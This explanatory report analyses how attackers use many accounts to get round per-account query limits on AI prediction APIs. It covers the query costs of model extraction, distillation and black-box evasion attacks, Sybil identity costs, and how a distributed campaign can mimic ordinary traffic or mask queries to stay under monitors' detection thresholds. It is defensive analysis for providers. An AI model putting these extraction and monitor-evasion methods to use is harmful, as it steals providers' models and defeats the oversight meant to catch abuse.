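# Per-account query limits and attackers who use many accounts

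## Accounts, query limits and the attacks they are meant to stop

Many companies that train AI models keep the models on their own servers and sell access through a prediction API, an interface that lets customers send inputs to a model and get its outputs without access to the model itself. For example, a photo site might submit pictures and get labels back, or a programmer might submit text and get text back. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe the benefits and risks of this arrangement. Customers usually pay by the query and need neither the hardware nor the expertise to run a model. But anyone allowed to query a model can also use those queries to learn how it works, find where it fails or build another like it.

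Providers respond by limiting how much each account can query and by monitoring accounts for suspicious queries. Because both measures apply to each account separately, an attacker can weaken them by spreading the work over many accounts and pooling the answers. How well the limits still work then depends largely on how much each additional account costs the attacker.

### What the provider sees

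For each query, the provider knows which account sent it, the input, the model's answer and the time. It normally also has some payment details and the sender's network address. These are weak evidence of who is behind the account, since one card can pay for several accounts and a whole office can share one network address.

An account is whatever unit the provider counts against the limit, and that unit is often not a person. Anthropic sets limits per organization, according to *Rate limits*, its documentation for developers who use its Claude models. OpenAI does the same, and tells customers in *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* that its limits "are not individual user allowances". Many employees may therefore legitimately share one account. The problem this report covers is one person using many accounts.

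### Evasion

Two kinds of attack need many queries. In an evasion attack, the attacker queries the model repeatedly to find a slightly changed input that it misclassifies. For example, someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past an automatic filter looks for a change to the pixels that no human would notice but that makes the filter label the picture harmless.

An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which to change it to make the wrong label more likely. With only a prediction API, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the API's answers. The obvious way is to query the API twice for each pixel value, once with the value raised slightly and once with it lowered. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, this takes 536,406 queries to produce one gradient estimate, which the attacker can use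 for one small change to the image.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, gave an early statement of the attacker who cannot afford this. Their query-limited attacker has a budget of L queries and must find the altered image within it. The method changes all the pixels at once. The attacker adds a faint pattern of random noise to the image and asks how probable the model finds the target label, then subtracts the same pattern and asks again. If the probability rose with the pattern and fell without it, the pattern points roughly the right way. Averaging over n such queries gives the estimate

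g = (1/σn) · Σ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ),

where x is the current image, δᵢ a noise pattern, σ its strength and F the probability that the model returns. The experiments used n = 50, which is 25 patterns and their 25 opposites. The attacker then moves every pixel one small step in the direction of the estimate, pulls back any pixel that has strayed too far from the original, and starts again from the new image. A budget of L queries therefore buys L/50 steps.

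Ilyas and colleagues ran this against a standard image classifier, choosing a random wrong label as the target for each picture. They also tried two harder settings, in which the attacker sees less of each answer. The last column below gives the cost of the median number of queries at $2.40 per thousand, the price they quote for a commercial image filter of the time.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at $2.40 per 1,000 |
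|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 | about $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | about $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | about $6,480 |

The counts are old and describe only one image classifier, but they indicate the scale of the early work and how steeply the number of queries needed rises as the provider returns less information. The same team also used the method to make Google's commercial image-labelling service mistake a photograph of skiers for a dog, though with a larger permitted change to the pixels.

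Ilyas and colleagues attribute the query budget L to the attacker's limited time or money, whereas a provider's cap applies to an account. The two limits coincide only when the attacker has a single account.

### Extraction and distillation

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to chosen queries. The attacker may use the copy to avoid the provider's fees or to learn about the original's training data. A good copy can also help with evasion, because the attacker can search for misclassified inputs on it and try only the finished result on the original.

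Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this could take. Their simplest case is logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the sum into a probability p between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows p can undo the squeezing:

w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β = ln(p / (1 − p)).

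The attacker chose the x values and the API returned p, so every answer gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers in the model. With d + 1 suitable answers, the attacker can solve for all of them. On the data sets that Tramèr and colleagues tried, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time.

They went on to attack live services, using models they had set up themselves as targets. On Amazon, they copied a model that recognizes handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and one that predicts income with 1,485 queries. On BigML, a smaller company that let customers charge others to use their models, they copied two decision trees with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. Each copy agreed with its original on every input tested.

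Attackers could still extract a model when the API returned only a label and no probability, but they needed more queries. For one common type of model, they needed 26,000 on average, about a hundred times as many as with probabilities. When the API did return probabilities, a nearly perfect copy of a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took five queries per parameter.

Nobody could apply that arithmetic to a present-day language model with billions of parameters, and a copier doesn't need to. A copier can instead use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Without permission, this is a form of model extraction. The aim is a model that behaves like the original on the tasks the copier cares about, whatever its parameters. Zhao and colleagues cite work that used very modest resources to reach performance like that of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The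 companies alleged distillation in the campaigns they reported in 2026.

### Three controls

A rate limit is a cap on how many queries an account may send per unit of time. Providers often enforce it with a token bucket, in which each token is a permit to send one query, unrelated to the text tokens that language models read. For example, an account's bucket might hold up to ten permits and gain one per second until it is full. If a customer who has been idle sends fifteen queries at once, ten go through and the provider refuses five. Three seconds later, three more can pass. Over any T seconds, the provider accepts at most 10 + T queries from the account. Under this limit, the 11,550 queries of the median evasion attack would take about three hours and twelve minutes.

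Real limits are usually looser. Anthropic uses a token bucket and allows 1,000 to 4,000 requests per minute on its lowest standard tier, depending on the model, with separate caps on input and output text. At 1,000 requests per minute, 11,550 queries take less than twelve minutes. The stated purposes of these limits are to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly among customers and keep customers from overspending by accident. A cap high enough for a busy honest customer will not slow an attacker much.

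A query budget is the total number of queries that an account may send, or that an attack is assumed to have. Providers come closest to this with monthly spending caps. Anthropic's are $500, $1,000 and $200,000 on its three standard tiers, and an organization that reaches its cap must wait until the first of the next month or ask for a higher one. OpenAI's *Rate limits* also describes an approved monthly usage limit for each organization. Because these caps reset every month, they limit how fast a patient attacker can send queries more than how many the attacker can send in total.

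The third control is a detector of unusual queries, which both attacks produce. The fifty queries used to estimate one gradient are nearly identical pictures, which few ordinary customers would send. The random inputs that Tramèr and colleagues used resemble no real customer's data. A per-account monitor judges each account only by its own queries, while a pooled detector compares each query with those of all users.

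Most of these controls depend on attackers not spreading their queries over many accounts. The rate limit protects a model only if the attacker can send queries no faster than one account allows. A budget works only if someone who has used it up cannot start again with another account, and a per-account monitor works only if enough of the telltale pattern builds up in one account's history. The pooled detector works across accounts, but it requires the queries of one campaign to resemble each other, or at least to differ from everyone else's.

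Providers know that opening a new account is easier than building up a long record. Anthropic says that, to help prevent fraud and abuse, it may start new organizations on limits below the standard ones, and it raises those limits as the organization builds up a history. This makes a new account less useful to an attacker than an old one.

### One attacker, many accounts

A Sybil attacker gets round these assumptions by controlling many accounts on a prediction API that look like separate users. The term comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers cooperate without a central server. These networks protect themselves by giving the same task to several machines and trusting that most are honest. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur pointed out that this fails if the several machines are really one. He distinguished the entity, which is the party at the other end,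 from the identity, which is the name under which it appears, and called the forging of multiple identities by one entity a Sybil attack.

Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic conditions. A natural defence is to make every newcomer prove that it has some resource, for example by solving a hard computational puzzle. Douceur showed that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If the tests do not all take place at the same moment, the attacker can reuse the same resource for each one and create any number of identities.

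An API provider is a central authority, so Douceur's theorem does not show that its per-account limits must fail. But a provider can issue accounts without verifying that each belongs to a different party. Douceur noted that systems which identify machines by their network addresses rely, often implicitly, on the organizations that assign those addresses. A provider that uses payment cards or telephone numbers to tell customers apart similarly relies on banks and telephone companies. His second result also applies here. If an attacker can pass a check once and reuse the same resource to pass it for the next account, the check does not limit the number of accounts.

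Pooling answers across accounts works because an answer is equally useful whichever account receives it. In the logistic regression attack, the attacker can choose random query points before seeing any answers, and each answer gives a separate equation. The largest of those models took 113 queries, so an attacker with 113 accounts could send one query from each, and no single account's record would look suspicious. Distillation can be split across accounts in much the same way, since someone copying a model can write most of the questions beforehand and send them in any order.

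Some extraction attacks are harder to divide among accounts. To copy a decision tree, Tramèr and colleagues had to choose each query based on earlier answers. Their better attacks on APIs that return only labels worked in rounds, and in each round they queried the inputs about which the copy was least certain. The queries within a round do not depend on one another, so the attacker can divide them freely.

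Extraction can replace an attack that must be carried out step by step. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Earlier researchers had reconstructed faces from it using about 20,600 queries per face. Reconstructing all 40 this way would have taken some 800,000 queries, with each batch depending on the results of the last. Tramèr and colleagues instead sent 41,216 queries chosen in advance, built an approximate copy of the model, and reconstructed all the faces from the copy on their own computer.

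Evasion by gradient estimation depends on earlier answers, because each step starts from the image that the last step produced, but the queries within a step can all be sent at once. The median attack of 11,550 queries consists of 231 steps of 50 queries. An attacker with 50 accounts can send one query per step through each account, use the answers to compute the next image, and repeat. Each account then sends 231 queries, where a lone account would have sent 11,550. Using more than 50 accounts would not make the attack faster, since the 231 steps must still follow one another, but it would further reduce each account's share of the queries.

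The same goes for the token bucket. Ten accounts have ten buckets, which together start with a hundred permits and gain ten a second, so the time needed falls from three hours and twelve minutes to about nineteen minutes. The attacker pays the same amount for the queries, plus whatever the nine extra accounts cost to obtain.

The two attacks differ in what a provider can still detect after the work is split across accounts. If fifty accounts each send a nearly identical picture within the same second, a provider can easily notice by comparing queries across accounts, but not by looking at each account alone. The queries in an extraction attack need not resemble each other.

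## Theory: what splitting queries over many accounts costs

An attacker who splits queries over many accounts must spend resources on the accounts as well as the queries. The identity cost is everything the attacker must spend to get one more usable account, including money, time and effort. A per-account query limit restrains attackers only if this cost is high enough, and the threshold can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

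### The attacker's bill

Suppose an attack needs Q queries at a price of p each, the provider lets each account send at most q queries, and the identity cost is c. The attacker needs

n = Q/q accounts, rounded up,

and pays

nc + Qp.

The attacker would pay Qp even without a cap. Ignoring rounding, nc equals Qc/q, so the total bill is Q(p + c/q). The cap therefore adds c/q to the price of each query. This surcharge is noticeable only if c is comparable with qp, the price of one account's full quota.

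For example, suppose an attack needs Q = 1,000,000 queries, each account is limited to q = 1,000 queries, and each query costs p = $0.01. The queries cost $10,000 however the attacker divides them among accounts. The attack takes 1,000 accounts, and each sends $10 worth of queries. If an account costs $1 to obtain, splitting adds $1,000, or 10%, to the bill. At $10 per account the bill doubles, and at $0.10 it rises by 1%.

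Even a doubled bill won't stop an attacker who expects to gain much more. If the attack is worth V, it stops paying when

c > (V − Qp)/n.

With V at $1,000,000, the break-even identity cost is $990. If the provider instead detects the attacker's accounts and bans each one after 100 queries, the attacker needs 10,000 accounts and the break-even cost falls to $99. The result is much the same if every query carries a 1% risk of a ban, because an account then lasts about 100 queries on average.

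In *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack*, Margolin and Levine apply the same reasoning to Sybil attacks in general. They look for a critical value for each combination of system and attacker's goal. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of the goal divided by the cost of an identity exceeds that critical value. Here, once the query bill is subtracted from V, the critical value is n.

V is the hardest of these numbers for a provider to know. If an attacker values the result at $10 million, the break-even cost with bans after 100 queries is $999 instead of $99.

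Many caps reset every month, so an attacker who can wait ten months gets 10,000 queries from each account in the example and needs only 100 accounts. The provider can remove this saving by making the identity cost recur. If each account costs c every month, 100 accounts for ten months cost as much as 1,000 accounts for one month.

### What honest customers pay

An honest customer with one account also pays the per-account cost c, but may have few queries to spread it over. If c is $990, an attacker who uses up every quota pays an extra 99 cents per query, while a customer who sends 50 queries pays an extra $19.80 for each.

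A lower cap reduces the identity cost the provider has to impose, which helps light users. The table continues the example with V at $1,000,000. The last two columns show what honest customers would spend on accounts at the break-even cost if they could open as many as they need.

| Cap per account | Accounts the attack needs | Break-even identity cost | Customer with 50 queries pays | Customer with 50,000 queries pays |
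|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | $9,900 | $9,900 | $49,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $990 | $990 | $49,500 |
| 100 | 10,000 | $99 | $99 | $49,500 |
| 10 | 100,000 | $9.90 | $49.50 | $49,500 |

The heavy customer pays $49,500 at every cap, for queries that cost $500, because deterring the attack takes a surcharge of 99 cents per query. A customer who fills whole quotas pays that surcharge just as the attacker does. If the provider allows only one account per customer, a lower cap is even worse for heavy users, who can't send any queries above it. The provider can raise the cap for customers it trusts, but then an attacker will want those accounts. To deter the attack, an account with a cap of 50,000 would have to cost $49,500 to obtain.

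If a provider bans only attackers, honest customers are better off than under a low cap because they keep their full quotas. In practice, providers also ban some honest customers, who then have to pay c again or leave.

The total cost to honest customers can also exceed the harm from an attack. If a provider with 100,000 honest customers adds $99 to the cost of each account, those customers bear $9.9 million in extra costs. That is hard to justify for stopping one attack worth $1 million, though it might be reasonable if many attackers were waiting.

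### Where Q comes from

The number of queries an attack needs usually comes from experiments with a particular method. For example, the median evasion attack of Ilyas and colleagues took 11,550 queries, which means 12 accounts at 1,000 queries each. But an experiment shows only that a given number of queries was enough. A better method may need fewer, which would raise the break-even identity cost. If a better attack cut Q from 1,000,000 to 100,000 in the running example, the attacker would need 100 accounts and the break-even cost would be $9,990. To be sure of its calculation, a provider needs to know the minimum number of queries that any attack must use.

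Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, proved some lower bounds of this kind for evasion. Their attacker queries a classifier and then commits to a rule that gives a small change for every possible input. The rule succeeds if it causes at least half the errors that someone with full knowledge of the model could cause. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can do this for at least 99% of the training sets that might have produced the model. The attacker makes these queries once and can then attack any input, whereas the attacker in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments starts again with each picture.

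The attacker in these proofs has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct answers, the data distribution and the training method. The attacker doesn't know the training set or any random choices made during training. Someone who also knew those could retrain the model without making any queries.

The main proof works by counting. Each query gets a yes or a no, so Q queries can produce at most 2^Q different series of answers, and the attacker can end up with at most 2^Q different rules. Suppose that no single rule works on more than a share w of the models that training might have produced. Then all the rules together work on at most a share 2^Q · w. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs 2^Q · w to be at least 0.99, so

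Q ≥ log₂(0.99 / w).

If no rule works on more than one in a million of the possible models, the bound guarantees only 20 queries. To guarantee a million queries, that fraction would have to be about 2^-1,000,000. The bound is therefore useful only when the possible models differ enormously in where they make mistakes.

Głuch and Urbanke found such a case in a toy problem with points on two parallel lines. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Its mistakes in one place depend only on the examples nearby, so what the attacker learns about one stretch helps little elsewhere. The number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the classifier instead separates the two lines with a straight boundary, the attacker only has to find two points on that boundary, which takes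 a few queries regardless of the training set's size.

They also studied a small neural network that separates points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. For this network, they argue for a bound proportional to d, but they prove it only for a simplified version of the network's mistakes. They expect about d² queries to be enough for an attack, since roughly d² numbers describe the network's boundary.

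These are small synthetic problems, and the bounds do not carry over to the large networks that companies sell access to. The bounds also assume yes-or-no answers, and attackers usually need fewer queries when an API returns probabilities. Providers of commercial models therefore mostly have to rely on the query counts of known attacks, and the break-even costs they calculate from those counts may be too low.

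In distillation the attacker can choose Q more freely, because a rougher copy may be good enough. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates the query budget Q from the data budget D, the number of different prompts the attacker has. An attacker with more queries than prompts can repeat prompts, for example to replace a wrong answer. Under a per-account cap, extra accounts raise Q but do not raise D. The paper counts only queries and prompts as costs to the attacker, not training. V in the formula above must therefore be the value of the copy after the attacker has paid for prompts and training.

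### The provider as the authority

So far we have taken c as given, but it depends on how well the provider can tell customers apart. In a network without a central authority, a party with ample resources can pass a resource test several times, and Douceur showed that relying on other members to vouch for newcomers is no safer.

Suppose a network accepts any newcomer for whom five members vouch. Five dishonest members can then vouch for as many invented names as they like. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a single party with minimal resources can appear under one name to the first five members, under another to the next five, and so on. In a network of 1,000 honest members, this yields 200 names, each vouched for by five members.

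An API provider issues every account itself, so users don't have to vouch for each other, but it still has to find out who is behind each account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but that Douceur gives no method for ensuring each party gets exactly one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which can be costly and slow. The authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

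A provider that relies on a telephone company's checks instead takes on another risk, because c can fall if telephone numbers become cheaper, even if the provider changes nothing. Douceur warned that changes to a borrowed system can undermine the security of whoever depends on it. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which weakened the central control over addresses that one storage network had assumed.

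An account may also cost less than it seems to, because one telephone number or device can support several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the saving in *Identity Amortization*. If a number costs K and supports up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost s that can't be shared, an attacker who fills every number pays K/m + s per account, while an honest customer with one account pays K + s.

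In the running example with bans after 100 queries, the break-even identity cost was $99. If a number costs $90 and the other costs are $9, an honest customer pays exactly $99. But if one number can support five accounts, the attacker pays only $18 + $9 = $27 per account. The 10,000 accounts then cost $270,000 and the whole attack costs $280,000, which leaves a profit of $720,000 on a goal worth $1 million.

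The provider could respond by making numbers more expensive. To bring the attacker's cost back to $99 per account, a number would have to cost $450, and the honest customer would pay $459. Raising the costs that cannot be shared from $9 to $81 would have the same effect on the attacker, but the honest customer would pay only $171. Allowing only one account per number restores the $99 without changing the honest customer's bill. However, the provider then has to know which accounts belong to which number, and people with good reasons to keep several accounts on one number could no longer do so.

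Sometimes a price rise affects only honest users. Maleki and colleagues studied telephone verification, where an honest newcomer might buy a single-use code while an attacker buys SIM cards and uses each for five accounts. When a card cost three times as much as a code, raising the price of codes cost the attacker nothing. Limiting each card to three accounts removed the attacker's advantage, because a card at that price saves money only from the fourth account on. Using published prices from 2013 and 2014, they found that assuming a separate number for every account overstated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The prices are old, and the system may have allowed more than the five accounts per card that researchers observed.

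Their calculation covers accounts that share a number at the same time. If an attacker can also reuse a number for one account after another, the cost per account falls further.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

Free identities also make it risky to trust new users. Friedman and Resnick studied this with a simple game in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). Members of a community meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. In each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

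When names are permanent, cooperation is easy to sustain. Members cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, so a cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 later. If members can change names for free, a cheater can return as a newcomer with a clean record, so treating newcomers well makes cheating profitable. Members could agree to all cheat forever after the first offence, but then one accident or one malicious member would end all cooperation.

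A more robust arrangement lets established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept this until they have a record of their own. These losses are the newcomers' dues, and a cheater who changes names has to bear them again. If a tenth of the members leave in each round, collecting dues in about 58% of rounds is enough to deter cheating, and the average gain per member falls from 1 to about 0.95.

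Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than letting established members take something from newcomers. Newcomers must on average be worse off than established members, or people would gain by cheating and coming back under a new name. Letting established members take from newcomers creates this difference with the least waste, because the established members gain part of what the newcomers lose. Honest newcomers lose out too, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheaters.

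A low starting limit on new API accounts restricts attackers and honest newcomers alike. Suppose a new account may send 100 queries in its first month and 1,000 a month after that. An attacker whose accounts never last past the first month needs 10,000 accounts to send a million queries, compared with 1,000 if new accounts had the full limit from the start. Honest newcomers have to wait a month for the full limit.

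The comparison is limited because members in Friedman and Resnick's game use one name at a time. A Sybil attacker can let 1,000 accounts age during the same month, so they take no longer to age than one account would. Dues paid in money, however, rise with the number of accounts.

Friedman and Resnick also considered charging an entry fee, and found that it can keep out poor members who would have been honest. In their example, losing a given sum matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones. The fee must be at least 100 to deter a rich member from cheating for a gain of 1, but a poor member who stays for the average ten rounds gains at most 10 and won't join. An API that charged an entry fee would have the same problem if its attackers were well funded and many of its honest users were students.

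They also mention a bond, which members forfeit if an authority finds that they have misbehaved. They saw the need for an authority as a drawback, but an API provider already is one. Suppose every new customer prepays $100 for queries at one cent each, and the provider bans an attacker's account after 100 queries and keeps the remaining $99. That $99 is the break-even cost per account in the running example. Honest customers lose nothing if they eventually use their credit, unless the provider bans them by mistake. The bond deters attackers only if the provider can detect their accounts, because otherwise they can spend all the credit.

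Friedman and Resnick preferred a solution in which each person could obtain only one identifier per community. A trusted intermediary would check who the person is, and a cryptographic method would keep it from learning which identifier that person received. Cheaters could then no longer start over, and newcomers would not have to pay dues. Someone could still collect several identifiers by using other people's identities, but Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. Here, c would be the cost of getting one more person to lend their identity.

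## Theory: when shared work cannot be seen in the queries

A provider that can't make accounts expensive can still try to find the ones that work together. Shared payment cards or network addresses may link them, but a careful attacker keeps those separate, so the provider has only the queries to go on. The queries may not be enough, either because the campaign behaves so much like ordinary customers that its queries contain no trace of it, or because they contain a trace that no computer could find in a reasonable time.

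Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, analyzes the problem statistically in four propositions. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, who presents the propositions as standard arguments applied to a new problem. The provider examines one week of traffic at a time. Each colluding account sends about as many queries as a typical customer, so none stands out by volume. The provider has every query and the records of past weeks, and wants a test that raises an alarm in weeks with an extraction campaign. The false-alarm rate α is the share of weeks without a campaign in which the test raises an alarm.

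### Harmless groups that look like campaigns

Any test for coordinated accounts will flag some honest customers, because they coordinate too. Khilar gives the examples of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. Suppose the test scores each group of accounts by how unusual its shared pattern of queries is, and raises an alarm when the week's highest score passes a threshold. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the threshold has to be at least as high as the top harmless score in 99 weeks out of 100. Khilar calls the lowest threshold that does this the benign-coordination barrier. It depends only on ordinary traffic, so a provider can measure it before any attack happens.

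The first proposition is that if a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, no test with false-alarm rate α can catch the campaign with probability above α/π.

For example, a lookalike group might appear in 5% of weeks without a campaign, while the test's false-alarm rate is limited to 1%. In 1,000 such weeks, the lookalike is present in 50 and the test may raise at most 10 alarms. Even if all 10 alarms fall in those 50 weeks, the test fires in only 20% of them. A week with the campaign is statistically the same as a week with the lookalike, so the test catches the campaign at most 20% of the time.

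This limit holds for every test, however much computing power the provider has. The provider can raise it only by accepting more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the limit in the example would be 60%. If a lookalike appears every week, the test does no better than a random alarm. If lookalikes appear in fewer than 1% of weeks, the limit exceeds 100% and doesn't constrain the test.

The assumptions are strict. The harmless group must match the campaign in the whole pattern of queries across its accounts, not just in topic. The group's behaviour must also be independent of what everyone else does that week. A campaign that draws its questions from a textbook is unlikely to meet these conditions. A relay is the most likely to meet them, because it forwards real requests from many ordinary people through accounts it controls. Companies reported relays in 2026. But a relay that mixes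 several people's conversations in one account may still look different from a single customer, and Khilar did not test this.

### More customers, more lookalikes

Harmless groups cause trouble even when none matches the campaign exactly, because the campaign has to outscore all of them. The second proposition assumes that the groups' scores are independent of one another and that the number of groups per week follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at random. Let ν be the average number of groups per week and F(τ) the share of harmless groups that score above a threshold τ. The chance that no harmless group passes the threshold in a given week is then

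exp(−ν · F(τ)).

Setting this equal to 1 − α gives F(τ) ≈ α/ν. With a 1% false-alarm rate and an average of one harmless group per week, a campaign must outscore 99% of harmless groups to be flagged. With 100 harmless groups per week, it must outscore 99.99% of them. If the number of groups grows with the number of customers, the threshold rises too. It rises slowly if extremely coordinated harmless groups are very rare, and much faster if they are fairly common.

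Khilar's data contradict this model. In real chat traffic, the threshold for the paper's main score stayed flat as the number of accounts grew. One likely reason is that this score compares two measurements within the same group, so changes in population size largely cancel out. The threshold did rise for another score, which takes the highest value over as many as 20 groups. Khilar therefore uses the proposition only as a qualitative guide. In a simulation with synthetic users, a single tightly coordinated harmless group per observation window was enough to eliminate detection. A provider has to measure its threshold because it can't calculate it from its number of customers.

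### How long a difference takes to show

The harmless lookalike in the earlier example appears in only 5% of weeks, whereas a campaign may run every week. The chance that the lookalike appears in both of two given weeks is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. So a provider that can recognise the pattern may be able to detect a campaign over several weeks even if it is hard to catch in any single week.

The third proposition says how long this takes. Let P₀ be the distribution of weekly scores without a campaign and P₁ the distribution with one. Their relative entropy D is the average, over weeks with a campaign, of ln(P₁/P₀) for the score observed. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Evidence from separate weeks adds up, and the best possible test raises the alarm when the total reaches about ln(1/α). On average this takes about

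ln(1/α) / D weeks.

Here α is the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and no longer the chance in each week.

For example, suppose the provider records only whether a weekly detector fired, and the detector fires in 20% of weeks with a campaign and 1% of weeks without one. Then D = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.99), or about 0.43. At α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so the provider needs about 11 weeks. If the attacker disguises the campaign better and the detector fires in only 10% of weeks with a campaign, D falls to about 0.14 and the provider needs about 32 weeks, roughly three times as long.

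An attacker who finishes in four weeks escapes detection in both cases. The calculation also assumes that weeks are independent, that the campaign continues unchanged, and that the provider knows both distributions. A real provider doesn't know P₁ because it can't predict what a campaign will look like. Khilar replaces the unknown ratio with a measure of how extreme each week's score is compared with past traffic. With 320 past observation windows, no single week can contribute more than about 2.24 towards the 4.6 needed, so even a blatant campaign takes about three weeks to flag.

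Ordinary traffic also changes over time, so several patterns may count as ordinary. D then measures the distance from the campaign to the nearest one. If the campaign matches any of them exactly, D = 0 and waiting for more queries doesn't help detect it.

### The least detectable campaign

An attacker wants to make D as small as possible while still getting useful answers, and the fourth proposition identifies the best way to do this. Suppose a share p of ordinary users' queries are useful to the attacker, for example because they ask the model to solve mathematics problems, and the attacker wants a larger share, t. The campaign closest to ordinary traffic reuses real users' prompts and changes only the share that are useful, from p to t. The provider's only clue is then the excess of useful queries. Purpose-written questions would add a second clue, because their wording would also differ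 from that of real ones.

Each query then contributes on average

d = t · ln(t/p) + (1 − t) · ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

to the provider's evidence, and no test based on the queries can extract more. In WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, Khilar measured p = 1.48%. If half the attacker's queries are useful, d is about 1.42. A provider that knew which accounts to watch could then reach the 4.6 it needs after three or four queries on average. A provider usually doesn't know which accounts to watch, and Khilar's detectors, which had to find them, almost never caught this campaign in real traffic.

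To stay hidden even from a provider that does know, the attacker must keep t close to p. In that range d is approximately (t − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). Over n queries the attacker sends n(t − p) more useful queries than an ordinary group would. Keeping the total evidence below ln(1/α) limits this excess to about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)).

At 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks, n is 19,680. Ordinary users would send about 291 useful queries out of that total. Under the formula, the attacker can send about 51 more, which raises the useful share from 1.48% to 1.74%. Because the excess grows with the square root of n, the attacker has to send four times as many queries to double it. The table uses the same p and a 1% false-alarm rate.

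| Weeks at 1,640 queries | Queries sent | Useful queries expected anyway | Extra useful queries | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19,680 | 291 | 51 | 1.74% |
| 48 | 78,720 | 1,165 | 103 | 1.61% |
| 400 | 656,000 | 9,709 | 297 | 1.53% |

An attacker who wants 10,000 useful queries has to send about 656,000 in total. At one cent per query this costs $6,560 instead of $100, and with a cap of 1,000 queries per account it takes 656 accounts instead of 10. More accounts shorten the 400 weeks but don't reduce the number of queries, because the limit depends on the total. The cost is still small for someone who values the result at a million dollars.

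The limit applies only to the average time a provider needs, so a provider may sometimes succeed sooner. It also assumes that the attacker has a stock of real users' prompts and knows how common the useful kind is.

Khilar also considers a provider that can tell what type of user each account is but not which accounts collude. The attacker can then make each colluding account imitate an ordinary user who happens to ask useful questions. Each one looks completely normal, and the only clue is that there are slightly too many of them. If such users make up a share r of A accounts, the attacker can add about

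√(2Ar · ln(1/α) / (w(1 − r)))

accounts for w weeks before the surplus becomes noticeable.

In WildChat, r was 0.25%, so 100,000 accounts would include about 250 mathematics users in a typical week, and chance alone would move that number by about 16 either way. An attacker can hide about 14 accounts for twelve weeks, or about 48 for a single week. With a hundred times as many customers, the attacker could hide ten times as many accounts. This calculation assumes that customers are independent. If the number of mathematics users rises and falls with the school term, the surplus is harder to notice and the attacker can hide more accounts.

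### Queries that only look random

In all of these results, the attacker stays hidden by sending queries like those of ordinary users, which limits how useful the queries can be. Cryptography lets the attacker send very useful queries that look like random noise to anyone else.

*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) begins with a biologist who wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity, but whose experiments are all public. She wants to choose experiments that give her the answer without revealing it to an observer. More generally, a learner chooses inputs to an unknown function and receives the outputs, while an observer records every input and output.

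The observer will see at least some inputs with their outputs, so Canetti and Karchmer require only that a simulator, a program given nothing but random examples of the function, can produce fake records that no efficient observer can tell from the real ones. The simulator has no information about what the learner is looking for, so the real records can't reveal it either.

The method relies on a problem called Learning Parity with Noise. The secret is a string of n bits. Its parity with another n-bit string x is 1 if the two strings both have a one in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the secret is 1011 and x is 1101, both have a one in two positions, so the parity is 0. Given about n random strings with their parities, anyone can recover the secret by solving linear equations. But if a small random fraction of the parities are wrong, nobody knows an efficient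 way to recover it, and the assumption is that none exists.

The simplest covert learner in the paper uses this to find an unknown parity function f:

1. The learner asks for the outputs of f on n random strings.
2. It secretly picks some of those strings, adds them together bit by bit (so that 1 + 1 = 0), and flips a few bits of the sum at random. The result is a mask. Under the assumption, nobody can efficiently tell it from a random string.
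3. It adds the mask to the query it really wants to ask, and sends the sum.
4. It removes the mask's effect from the answer. A parity of a sum is the sum of the parities, and the learner already has the outputs for the strings in the mask.

The flipped bits sometimes spoil an answer, but the learner can still find f if there is little enough noise. An observer sees only strings that look random.

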